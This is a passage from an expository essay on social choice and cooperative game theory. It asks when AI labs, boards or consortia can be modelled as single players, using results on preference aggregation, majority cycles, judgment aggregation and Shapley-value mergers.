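With three or more outcomes, both members can gain. Suppose each gives outcome A 90%, but one gives B 8% and C 2%, and the other reverses those two figures. With equal weights, the group gives A about 92% and B and C about 4% each. Each member's average welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because pooling moves probability from the outcomes they dispute to the one they both favour. Lee and colleagues also find sets of members for which no weights benefit everyone, and under ordinary averaging no weights ever do.

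Lee and colleagues had the parts of a neural network in mind, and their measure of welfare fits a lab poorly. By that measure, an accident would be a good outcome for a safety team that thinks it is likely.

### Syndicates that share risk

A group whose members care only about money can sometimes satisfy unanimity and still have consistent beliefs as a group. The economist Robert Wilson studied syndicates, which are groups that make a risky investment together and divide the proceeds. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), he found a case in which a syndicate acts like an individual whose attitude to risk and probabilities combine those of its members. He developed the idea into a general theory in 1968.

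Suppose two labs own a joint venture, and its profits depend on whether a warning sign appears in tests of a new model. Lab A gives the sign a probability of 0.2 and lab B gives it 0.8. Each lab's utility from receiving *x* million dollars is −e^(−*x*/20), so its risk tolerance is $20 million. It would be roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins it $20 million or loses it $10 million.

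If the labs have equal weights, their efficient contract splits the profits evenly and adds a side bet. Lab A pays lab B about $13.9 million if the sign appears, and lab B pays lab A the same amount if it doesn't. Under this contract, the venture ranks all projects as a single investor would with a risk tolerance of $40 million and a probability of 0.5 for the sign. That risk tolerance is the sum of the labs' tolerances, and the probability is the geometric average of their probabilities. If one lab had a higher risk tolerance, its probability would count for more in the average.

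This is consistent with Mongin's theorem because the labs still don't have one fixed utility function for who gets what. The division of the money depends on the warning sign, even though neither lab cares about the sign for its own sake. But outsiders see only which projects the venture chooses, and it chooses them as a single player would.

*The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result about which contracts let a group act as one player. Linear sharing, in which each member gets a fixed fraction of every extra dollar, is sufficient, but it is necessary only if the group has to act as one player whatever its members believe.

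The theory suits a consortium that shares profits better than one that decides whether to release a dangerous model, because two labs can divide $100 million in any proportion but can't arrange for only one of them to suffer a catastrophe.

### Weights that follow predictions

Members who can't trade money can still bet with their influence over later decisions. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied two parties who jointly set up an agent, such as a company or an AI system, and choose its policy in advance. They asked which policies are Pareto-optimal when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

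In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

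A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Whatever the colour, it gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above two-thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her share is below one-third, and halves the cake if her share is in between. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, it is indifferent between two divisions, but no way of breaking the tie gives both Alice and Bob 27.

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes what the agent should do instead. At each step, it should choose the action that maximises

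*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. *P*₁ is the probability the first party initially gave to everything the agent has since observed, and *E*₁ is the first party's expected utility from the action according to its own updated beliefs. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same quantities for the second party. The formula includes the probabilities because a party cares about each possible future in proportion to how likely it thought that future was. If both parties gave these observations the same probability, the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

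Suppose labs A and B, which assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the warning sign, form a consortium with equal weights. If the sign appears, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If the sign doesn't appear, they are 0.8 and 0.2. If a second, independent sign with the same probabilities follows the first, B's weight rises to about 0.94.

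Suppose that, once the sign has appeared, a pause in development would lower A's expected utility by two units and raise B's by one, according to each lab's own updated beliefs. With equal weights, the consortium would carry on, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. With the new weights it pauses, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. An outsider who had inferred the equal weights from the consortium's earlier decisions would wrongly predict that it would carry on. The outsider would make the same mistake even if they assumed that both labs had learned from the sign, because the changes in expected utility already include what the labs learned.

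A modeller can still treat the consortium as one player. Critch and Russell show that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be best for a single agent who is unsure which party's view of the world is right. The agent's initial probabilities for the two views are the parties' weights, and its goal is the goal of whichever party is right. The modeller needs to know both labs' predictions as well as their goals, so this version saves much less effort than an ordinary single-player model.

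The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs but still disagree, and that they leave the agent alone once they have set it up. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real parties usually keep some control, and that such a contract is useful only if they uphold it after the bets are settled. In the example, lab A has lost most of its influence just when the consortium wants to pause, so it has a strong reason to leave.

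Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that a trade based on incompatible beliefs is suspect because at least one side may be mistaken. They count a trade as an improvement only if some shared belief could make it attractive to everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice needs the chance of a red cake to be above two-thirds and Bob needs it to be below one-third. But labs that are confident in their own forecasts may still sign such a contract.

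### Members with different patience

A similar problem arises when members agree on the probabilities but differ in how much they care about the future. Economists usually measure patience with a discount factor, the value today of one unit of utility a year from now. Suppose a group gives equal weight to two members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and both get the same utility from any given payoff when it arrives.

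| The group's choice | Value of taking 1 | Value of waiting for 1.35 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now or 1.35 in a year | 1 | 1.35 × (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.945 | Take 1 |
| 1 in a year or 1.35 in two years | (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70 | 1.35 × (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.716 | Wait |

So the group plans today to wait when it faces the choice next year. When next year comes, the choice is between 1 now and 1.35 a year later, and the group takes the 1. Each member is consistent and the weights were equal at both dates, but an outsider might wrongly conclude that the group had changed its goals or that one member had gained power.

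The reversal happens because the impatient member cares so little about the distant future that the patient member dominates plans for it. When the group plans a year ahead, it in effect weights the impatient and patient members 0.5 to 0.9, or about 36% to 64%. When the year is up, it goes back to equal weights and breaks the plan. If it had kept the earlier weights, waiting would be worth 1.35 × 0.757 = 1.02 and it would stick to the plan.

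In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that if members with different discount factors share a common stream of benefits, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimity, not just a weighted sum, is either inconsistent over time or a dictatorship. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes two properties that are equivalent for an individual. Time consistency means sticking to the best plan, while time invariance means ranking options the same way when all their dates move by the same amount. A group that keeps the weights implied by its original plan is time consistent but not time invariant, so an outsider has to know when the plan began.

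Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one person chose between streams of payments for several people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of those choosing showed a present bias, meaning they were less patient about immediate choices than about later ones, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. The experiments tested individuals choosing for a group, and members who bargain or vote may behave differently.

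A modeller can still represent a group that resets its weights as a single player with a present bias. If members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the group values a unit of utility *t* years away at 1/(1 + *t*). This is hyperbolic discounting, which economists also use to describe people who keep putting off saving or exercise. A government that wants such a lab to delay a release next year would do better to get a binding agreement now, while the lab still plans to wait.

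## How internal decision rules affect whether a group acts as one

Labs tend to make decisions by a board vote, or by having a chief executive decide after hearing from the staff. They rarely average their members' utilities, beliefs or discount factors. The decision rule matters to a modeller because the same people, with the same goals and beliefs, can behave like a single player under one rule but not under another.

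### Majority votes that go in a circle

Suppose a lab's safety, commercial and research factions each have one vote on whether to accept a full audit, a limited audit or no audit.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Full | Limited | None |
| Commercial | Limited | None | Full |
| Research | None | Full | Limited |

The research team prefers a full audit to a limited one because it thinks a limited audit would take nearly as much of its time and convince nobody.

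In two-to-one votes, the safety and research factions choose a full audit over a limited one, safety and commercial choose a limited audit over none, and commercial and research choose no audit over a full one. Each faction ranks the options coherently, but the lab as a whole fails the consistency condition, so no utility function can describe its choices. The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles like this one in the 18th century.

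If the lab votes in two rounds, whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. If the first vote is between a full and a limited audit, the full audit wins but then loses to no audit. If the first vote is between a limited audit and no audit, the lab ends up with a full audit, and if it is between a full audit and no audit, the lab ends up with a limited one.

A fixed agenda makes the lab predictable but doesn't make it a single player. Suppose the lab always votes first between a full and a limited audit, then between the winner and no audit, and ends up choosing no audit. If the government then rules out full audits, the lab switches to a limited one. A single player would have no reason to change its choice after losing an option it wasn't going to choose.

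The same factions would rank the options coherently if research alone made the decision, or if the lab added up their utilities with fixed weights. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that other solutions are hard to find. List (2009) summarises his theorem in *The theory of judgment aggregation*. With three or more options, any rule that never produces a cycle makes one member a dictator if it meets three minimal conditions. The rule must handle any combination of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, and compare two options using only the members' rankings of those two. A weighted sum of utilities escapes the theorem because it also uses how strongly each member prefers one option to another.

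### When the middle member can stand in for the group

Majority voting works much better when factions differ along a single dimension, such as how much they favour caution over speed. In that case, a result published by the economist Duncan Black in 1948 can sometimes justify a single-player model, though Baucells and Shapley's theorem could not.

Black's result requires single-peaked preferences, which means that the options lie on a line and each member has a favourite and likes the options on either side of it less the further away they are. The research faction in the audit vote does not have single-peaked preferences, because it prefers both extremes to the limited audit between them.

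Suppose instead that the lab is voting on how long to test a model. Commercial wants 10 days, research wants 20 and safety wants 60. Research and safety prefer 20 days to anything shorter, and commercial and research prefer it to anything longer. So 20 days beats every other proposal, and a modeller can replace the lab with a single player who wants what research wants.

This player behaves differently from one who compromises between the factions. If a campaign makes safety more cautious, so that it wants 90 days, the average of the three favourites rises from 30 days to 40, but the vote still gives 20. The lab's decision does change if the campaign instead moves research from 20 days to 25.

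The median member can still lose if its favourite isn't among the options. Suppose a regulator allows only no testing or 40 days of it. Research would lose its server slot after 30 days, so it prefers no testing. Commercial wants 10 days but fears lawsuits over an untested model, so it joins safety in voting for 40. The majority overrules research, the middle faction, even though all three have single-peaked preferences. This can't happen if each faction ranks options only by how close they are to its favourite.

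The result also depends on the options varying along only one dimension. When three factions divide a fixed amount of computing time by majority vote, no split is stable, because two of them can always outvote the third and take its share. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that with two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other.

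### A board that contradicts itself

Boards also vote on statements of fact, and the results of these majority votes can also contradict each other. Suppose a three-person board has agreed to pause development of a model if and only if the model is dangerous and the lab's safeguards are inadequate.

| | The model is dangerous | Safeguards are inadequate | So we pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
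| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a lab's board can accept both reasons for a pause yet reject the pause itself, even when every director's views are consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. The board pauses if it votes on the reasons and derives its decision from them, but carries on if it votes only on the conclusion.

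An outsider who reads the minutes can easily mispredict the decision of a board that votes on the conclusion. Suppose a new test convinces director 3 that the model is dangerous. Director 3 now accepts both reasons for a pause and votes for it, so it passes by two to one. The outsider could miss this change because a majority of the board already thought the model was dangerous.

Voting on the reasons can also fail, because it can commit a group to a decision that every member opposes. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these reasons, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each reason passes by two votes to one. If the company votes on the reasons, it will give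 up the pay rise even though no worker wants to, which violates the unanimity condition that Harsanyi's theorem assumes.

The votes can be months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises tax cuts in January and higher defence spending in June, then must vote in September on whether to cut other spending. A lab might similarly announce in spring that its model is dangerous, admit in summer that its safeguards are inadequate, and refuse to pause in autumn. Outsiders may suspect bad faith or a change of leadership, even though no director has changed their mind.

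List and Pettit proved that other voting rules share this problem. No rule can always give the group a consistent position on every statement if it accepts any combination of consistent opinions, counts all members equally and treats all statements alike. On the board, "the model is dangerous", "safeguards are inadequate" and "we should not pause" each have two supporters, so such a rule must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and rejecting all three means accepting a pause while denying both of the reasons it requires.

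Pauly and van Hees later strengthened the theorem. List reports their result that if a rule must treat all statements alike but need not count members equally, the only rules left are dictatorships. So giving some directors more votes than others doesn't solve the problem unless one of them decides everything. List also points out that Condorcet's cycle is a special case of the same problem, in which the statements are comparisons such as "a full audit is better than a limited one".

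### How boards stay consistent

The simplest solution is to give someone authority to settle contradictions. List and Pettit think that directors play this role in many companies, though shareholders may revolt. A lab that relies on its chief executive to do this acts as one player even when the board's majority votes contradict each other, but its position then depends on who the chief executive is.

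A board can also agree in advance which statements to decide first. If it votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion from them, it stays consistent, but directors may disagree about what counts as a reason. A director who is certain that a pause would ruin the lab might start from that belief and infer that the safeguards must be good enough.

This method also gives directors a reason to vote insincerely. Director 2 thinks the model is dangerous but opposes a pause. By voting that the model is safe, they can remove the majority for the first reason and prevent the pause. Dietrich and List proved that a rule is immune to such manipulation only if both the group's view on each statement depends solely on the votes on that statement and extra support never hurts a statement. A board that derives its conclusion from its reasons fails the first condition. If its directors vote strategically,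 the minutes are unreliable evidence of what they believe.

A supermajority rule can prevent contradictions without a dictator or agreed priorities. For the pause decision, the board needs to accept a statement only if more than two-thirds of directors vote for it, which means five votes on a board of seven. If five directors accept each of the three contradictory statements, at most two reject each one, so there are at most six rejections in total. At least one of the seven directors must then accept all three, which is impossible if every director is consistent. However, the rule can leave the board deadlocked. If it splits four to three on whether the model is dangerous, it has no view on the matter, so a modeller has to know what happens by default.

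Ordinary majority voting may also work if the directors' views are similar enough. Suppose the directors can line up so that, on every statement, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. List and Pettit call this unidimensional alignment. With an odd number of directors, the majority then agrees with the middle director on everything, so the board is as consistent as that director. If director 3 thought that the model was safe and the safeguards adequate, the directors would line up in the order 1, 2, 3. The board would then share director 2's view that the model is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate.

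### A test based on changes

These results concern particular voting rules, but Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test that can apply to any group. In this test, a single-player model must predict the effects of changes made in a more detailed model. To count as one agent, the single player must also always choose what is best under one utility function.

To put the prediction requirement in symbols, let *M* be the detailed model and *M*′ the coarse one. A translation *τ* turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the coarse one. For example, it might keep a model's release date and leave out who voted for it. Another translation, *ω*, does the same for changes, so that a shift in three directors' tastes becomes a shift in the lab's tastes. Write *S*(*M*, *y*) for the set of results that are possible in equilibrium after a change *y*, where each result is a probability distribution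 over outcomes. The coarse model is valid if

*τ*(*S*(*M*, *y*)) = *S*(*M*′, *ω*(*y*))

for every change *y* that *ω* covers, and also when nothing changes. On the left, the modeller solves the detailed model and then simplifies the answer. On the right, the modeller simplifies first and then solves the coarse model.

A group can be one player for some questions and several for others, because the modeller chooses which changes to cover. The invented lab from the audit example can be modelled as one player when the government varies a payment that the factions split equally, but not when the government pays each faction separately.

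A stricter version of the test also requires every change in the coarse model to correspond to one in the detailed model. Without this requirement, a modeller could ask what the lab would do if it stopped caring about revenue, even though no change in its factions could bring that about. Jørgensen and colleagues use this version to prove that some groups aren't agents in any useful sense. If every team in a lab follows a fixed routine, and would keep following it even if the routine's consequences changed, the lab can't be an agent that adapts to its circumstances. The proof assumes that the coarse model leaves out nothing that the group responds to.

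### Two members who want the same thing

Members with identical goals can still fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share one utility function. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ.

Two teams in a lab might each have to choose between an old testing protocol and a better new one. A single player in charge of both teams would always choose the new protocol. When the teams choose separately, both using the new protocol is an equilibrium, but so is both using the old one, because neither team can gain by switching alone. The detailed model, which treats the teams as separate players, therefore has a possible outcome that the coarse single-player model leaves out. The lab fails the test for being modelled as a single player even though its teams agree completely about what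 they want.

The lab would pass if the teams reasoned like the agents Jørgensen and colleagues describe, who choose as if they were moving first and the other would then respond sensibly. Each team would see that if it adopted the new protocol, the other would follow, so both would adopt it. A manager who picks the protocol for both teams would have the same effect, as long as the teams obey.

### Five countries vote on pollution

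The five countries in Jørgensen and colleagues' pollution simulation had between 99 and 412 citizens each. The researchers set each citizen's *a*, the taste for pollution, between 0.35 and 0.65. They then lowered it by up to 0.1, and by more on average in some countries than in others.

In the coarse model, each country has a utility function of the same form as its citizens', *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², where *q* is its own pollution and *Q* is the world total. Its equilibrium pollution is

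*q* = *α*/2 − *δQ*,

where *α* = *A*/*B* and *δ* = *D*/*B*. The first number measures the country's taste for pollution, and the second measures how much it cuts back for each extra unit of world pollution. To estimate a country's *δ*, the researchers changed tastes only in the other countries, ten times, and recorded how its pollution responded. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 random changes to predict each country's *α* from the changes in its citizens' tastes, and tested the predictions on 500 new changes.

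The table compares the country model with a forecast that nothing changes.

| Voting rule | Total error compared with no-change forecast | Error for largest country | No-change error for largest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% lower | 0.022 | 0.468 |
| Median voting | 88.6% lower | 0.035 | 0.479 |
| Random dictator | 9.3% higher | 1.916 | 1.694 |

For scale, if every citizen had mid-range tastes, the largest country would emit about 3.4 units under the first rule.

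The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule picks the option with the highest total reported value and sets payments so that no faction can gain by misreporting. Suppose an audit is worth $6 million to a lab's safety faction but costs the commercial faction $4 million and the research faction $1 million. The total is positive, so the audit goes ahead and the safety faction pays $5 million, the amount the others lose. If the audit were worth only $4 million to the safety faction, it could still get the audit by claiming $6 million, but it would then pay $5 million for something worth $4 million.

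Under this rule, each country in the simulation maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has exactly the form *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², so the country is a single player, and the remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule unrealistic but useful as a benchmark, because they know the right answer.

Under median voting, each citizen names a preferred level of pollution given what the other countries emit, and the country adopts the middle one. The researchers started every country at zero and adjusted the levels repeatedly until no country had a reason to change its own. The citizens' preferences are single-peaked, so Black's result applies within each country at any given level of foreign pollution. But citizens differ in how strongly they react to foreign pollution, so a different citizen may be in the middle when foreign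 pollution changes. That is one reason to expect the country model to fit well but not perfectly.

Under the random dictator rule, the same change in tastes can lead to very different pollution levels, depending on which citizen each country draws. Under the other two rules, the total error of a no-change forecast roughly reflects the changes in tastes. Under random dictator, that error was almost four times as large, so most of the variation came from the draw. The network had to learn a small effect from very noisy results, which is probably why it did worse than the no-change forecast. The country model did worse than that forecast in all five countries.

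The researchers even adjusted their analysis in favour of the random dictator rule. The random draw makes a country's pollution and the world total rise and fall together, which would have distorted the estimate of *δ*. They therefore used the average of the citizens' own values instead.

Once the draw is over, though, each country has a single decision-maker with a utility function of the right form. A modeller who knew who the five dictators were and what they wanted could predict the outcome perfectly. The single-player model fails here because the modeller doesn't know who is in charge. It would fail for the same reason at a lab where the chief executive, the board and the investors each sometimes get their way and outsiders can't tell who is deciding at any given time.

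The simulation is a narrow test. The citizens are invented and all have quadratic utilities. The researchers tried only one change, a modest fall in the taste for pollution, and kept the voting rules and membership fixed. They also assumed that this change affects a country's *α* and not its *δ*, which they know to be true only for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. The test also favoured median voting, because a country choosing a single number can't get caught in a majority cycle. Median voting might score much worse for a lab that votes on testing, revenue and computing power together.

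### What the test would need from a real lab

To run the test on a real lab, a modeller would need a record of what each faction wanted before each decision and what the lab decided. Board minutes, staff surveys and investors' letters could supply some of this, but people who expect a vote may misstate their views. The modeller would also need to know which rule governed each decision. If a lab used one consistent procedure for safety decisions and another for commercial ones, pooling the decisions could make it look as if the lab used a random-dictator rule.

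The modeller would then need outside changes that affected one faction at a time. For example, a new liability law might make investors more cautious, or a rival's job offers might make staff more willing to leave. If the law also changed the board's view of the risks, the modeller couldn't tell which faction had caused the lab's response. To learn how the lab reacts to competitors, the modeller would need cases in which a rival's policy changed while the lab's own factions stayed the same.

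No lab makes enough major release decisions to match the simulation's 1,000 changes for training and 500 for testing. A modeller could use a much simpler translation than a neural network, perhaps one that assumes the chief executive's view always wins, and predict a handful of decisions in advance. Frequent small decisions, such as changes to prices or usage limits, would give more data, but the lab may not make them the way it decides whether to pause.

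Some failures would be hard to see even in a long record, because the test compares all the equilibria of the two models, but a real lab is in only one at a time. Two teams stuck with the old protocol would look just like a single player who prefers it. A modeller could tell them apart by having a manager switch both teams to the new protocol and then leave them alone. A single player would go back to the old protocol, while two teams would stay with the new one.

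## How merging players changes the Shapley value

Even if two labs want the same thing and always act together, modelling them as one player can give them a different share of a deal than modelling them as two. The number of players affects how the gains from cooperating are divided, so this choice can change the model's prediction of what a government has to give up to get the labs' agreement.

Cooperative game theory, which studies coalitions, gives a simple way to measure the effect of a merger. It starts from the worth of each coalition, written *v*(*S*), which is the total payoff that the players in the set *S* can secure by acting together, and leaves out individual offers and threats. A merger replaces two players with one who holds all their resources and adds to any coalition exactly what the two would have added by joining together.

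The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total in 1953. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the worth of those already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. With *n* players, the Shapley value of player *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

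where the sum covers every coalition *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and *s* is the number of players in *S*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in *S* arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* then adds.

Many people read the Shapley value as a fair division. In *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value*, McQuillin and Sugden (2018) argue that Shapley also meant it as a forecast of what rational bargainers can expect, and this is the reading that matters to a modeller. They list several bargaining games, some their own and some by other economists, in which players' expected payoffs match their Shapley values, at least under some conditions.

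### Two labs and a government

Suppose labs A and B could supply an AI system to a country's hospitals, but only with the consent of the government, G. The project is worth 1. If either lab can do the whole job, a coalition is worth 1 when it contains G and at least one lab, and 0 otherwise.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, G, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
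| B, A, G | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, G, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A lab adds value only if it arrives after the government and before the other lab, so each lab gets 1/6 and the government gets 2/3. McQuillin and Sugden analyse the same game under its traditional name, the glove game. One player owns a right-hand glove, two players each own a left-hand glove, and only a pair is worth anything.

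If the labs merge, only the merged lab and the government are left as players. Each has an even chance of arriving second and adding 1, so the merged lab gets 1/2, compared with the 1/3 the separate labs would have had between them. The labs gain because the government can no longer make them compete with each other.

Now suppose the project needs both labs, perhaps because one has the model and the other has the medical data. Only the coalition of all three is worth anything, so whoever arrives last adds 1 and each player gets 1/3. Merging now reduces the labs' combined share from 2/3 to 1/2, because two players who could each block the project become one. A similar result in bargaining theory is called the joint-bargaining paradox.

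Finally, suppose one lab would supply the northern hospitals and the other the southern ones, and each half of the project is worth 1/2 whether or not the other half goes ahead. Each lab splits its half with the government and gets 1/4. Together the labs get 1/2 whether or not they merge.

The merged lab has a Shapley value of 1/2 in all three versions, so a modeller who writes down only the two-player game can't tell whether the labs gained or lost by merging.

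### The three-player rule

A short derivation shows what the three versions have in common. It uses Harsanyi dividends, another idea of the economist behind the weighted-sum theorem. A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that the smaller coalitions inside it don't already account for. For a single player, it is just what that player can secure alone. For A and G together, it is *v*(AG) − *v*(A) − *v*(G). For all three players, subtracting the dividends of every smaller coalition leaves

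*D* = *v*(ABG) − *v*(AB) − *v*(AG) − *v*(BG) + *v*(A) + *v*(B) + *v*(G).

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the players who create it, as Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) explain in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*. This makes it easy to see what a merger changes. Whatever A and B can secure without the government goes to the labs in either case. A dividend that one lab creates with the government is split in half in either case. Only *D* is divided differently, because the labs hold two of the three shares in it when they are separate and one of two shares when they have merged. The labs' combined payoff therefore changes by

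*D*/2 − 2*D*/3 = −*D*/6.

| Version of the game | *D* | Labs' total when separate | Labs' total when merged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either lab can do the whole job | −1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | +1/6 |
| Each lab adds 1/2 independently | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The project needs both labs | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |

Merging is neutral exactly when *D* is zero. Most real cases lie between those in the table. If either lab could produce 80% of the project's value without the other, *D* is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the labs gain 0.1 by merging. *D* also depends on what players can do without the government. If the project needs both labs, but the labs could earn 0.4 together by selling abroad, *D* falls from 1 to 0.6, and they lose 0.1 by merging instead of 1/6.

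The formula for *D* is symmetric in the three players, so the same rule applies whichever two merge. When either lab can do the whole job, A and the government get a total of 5/6 if they stay separate and 1 if they merge, which leaves B with nothing. Every pair would gain 1/6 by merging, at the expense of the player left out, so we can't use the rule to predict which pair will merge.

McQuillin and Sugden use a general form of this symmetry to explain why bargainers might settle on the Shapley value. Under the Shapley value, A's loss if the government merges with B equals the government's loss if A merges with B, so neither has the stronger threat. They prove that the Shapley value is the only rule that balances threats this way, divides the full total, and splits the gains equally in two-player games.

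Merging two players changes their combined payoff by the sum, over all coalitions containing both, of −(*t* − 2)/(*t*(*t* − 1)) times the coalition's dividend, where *t* is the number of players in the coalition before the merger. This multiplier is negative whenever the coalition includes a third player. The two can therefore gain by merging only if some dividend is negative, which happens when players duplicate what others can do.

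The formula also implies that merging players changes nobody's total when all value comes from single players or pairs, because no coalition of three or more then has a dividend. Suppose several labs have contracts with several cloud companies, and no contract affects the value of another. A modeller can then treat any group of these labs as a single player without changing the group's total or what any cloud company gets.

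A merged player can have the right payoff without capturing everything about its members. In an example from Kępczyński and Skibski, players 1 and 2 can create one unit of a good together, and players 3 and 4 can create another. The pair {1, 2} gets 1, merged or not, and so does the pair {1, 3}. But only one unit is lost if players 1 and 2 leave, while both are lost if players 1 and 3 leave. They propose the Union Shapley value, which counts only one member's share of each dividend, however many members of the group share in it. It gives {1, 2} a value of 1/2 and {1, 3} a value of 1. A government that wants to know which two labs could do most damage by leaving a research programme needs this kind of measure, because the labs' bargaining payoff can't distinguish the two cases.

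### Exclusion and inclusion

*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives the general condition behind these results. Two players are complements if each adds more when the other is present, and substitutes if each adds less. They collude when a contract gives one of them control of both players' resources. Segal shows that collusion is profitable when outsiders reduce the complementarity between the two players, and unprofitable when outsiders increase it.

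In the three-player game, the complementarity between the labs is *v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) without the government and *v*(ABG) − *v*(AG) − *v*(BG) + *v*(G) with it. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives *D*, so −*D*/6 is the simplest case of Segal's condition.

Whether two labs gain by merging depends on how the government's presence changes their complementarity, not on whether they are substitutes or complements. Suppose no player can earn anything alone, any two players can earn 0.4 together, and all three can earn 1. The labs' complementarity is 0.4 without the government and 0.2 with it, so they are complements in both cases. They still gain 1/30 by merging, because the government reduces their complementarity.

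Segal treats collusion, such as a merger, as a combination of two simpler contracts, exclusion and inclusion. Under exclusion, lab A can keep lab B's resources out of a deal but can't use them itself. For example, B might promise not to supply the government unless A does. Under inclusion, A can use B's resources but can't stop B from using them too, as with a licence to B's technology.

An earlier version of the paper, Segal (2000), explains the split by the order in which players arrive. Exclusion delays B's contribution until A arrives, and is profitable when B and the other players are complements in A's absence. Inclusion brings B's contribution forward to when A arrives, and is profitable when B and the other players are substitutes in A's presence. After a merger, B always arrives with A, and the merger's profit is the sum of the profits from exclusion and inclusion. For the hospital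 project, these definitions give the following changes in the labs' combined payoff.

| Version of the game | Exclusion | Inclusion | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either lab can do the whole job | +1/6 | 0 | +1/6 |
| Each lab adds 1/2 independently | +1/12 | −1/12 | 0 |
| The project needs both labs | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

When either lab can do the whole job, the labs' entire gain from merging comes from exclusion. B's promise not to deal with the government without A raises their combined Shapley value as much as a full merger would. When the project needs both labs, the promise changes nothing, because B couldn't have gone ahead without A anyway, and inclusion lowers their combined value by removing B's separate veto.

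In the middle row, independent labs gain nothing by merging, but they could gain 1/12 from an exclusion agreement, as long as it gives A no right to use B's resources. Labs that cooperate usually do so through partial contracts like this one. A model that allows only separate players or a full merger leaves these contracts out, so a modeller might wrongly conclude that the labs have no reason to coordinate.

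Members can also shift credit among themselves without either contract. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, asked when this raises the group's total Shapley value. In their example, the managers of a company's search and email advertising reassign 12 points of their joint success to email alone. Their combined Shapley value stays the same if display advertising still adds as much to email as before, but rises by 2 if the reassignment reduces what display advertising adds to email by 12 points.

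This result supports the single-player model in a limited way. If two teams in a lab swap projects, a modeller who cares only about the lab's total can ignore the swap, but only if outsiders such as a cloud company or a regulator still add as much to each team as before.

### Staff facing management

The same logic applies when the members are workers and the outsider is their employer. Suppose a lab earns $120 million with both of its engineering teams, $90 million with only one and nothing with neither. The teams are close substitutes, so *D* is 120 − 90 − 90 = −60, in millions of dollars. If the teams bargain separately, they get $25 million each. If they bargain as one, they get $60 million together, which is $10 million more than their combined total from bargaining separately. But if the lab could earn only $30 million with only one team, *D* would be 60. The teams would then get $35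 million each by bargaining separately, and bargaining as one would cost them $10 million in total.

*Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) reaches the same conclusion using a different model. A firm has to reach agreements with two groups of workers, who decide before bargaining starts whether to organise jointly or separately. They form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements. Horn and Wolinsky model the bargaining as a strategic game instead of assuming the Shapley value, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on Shapley's formula.

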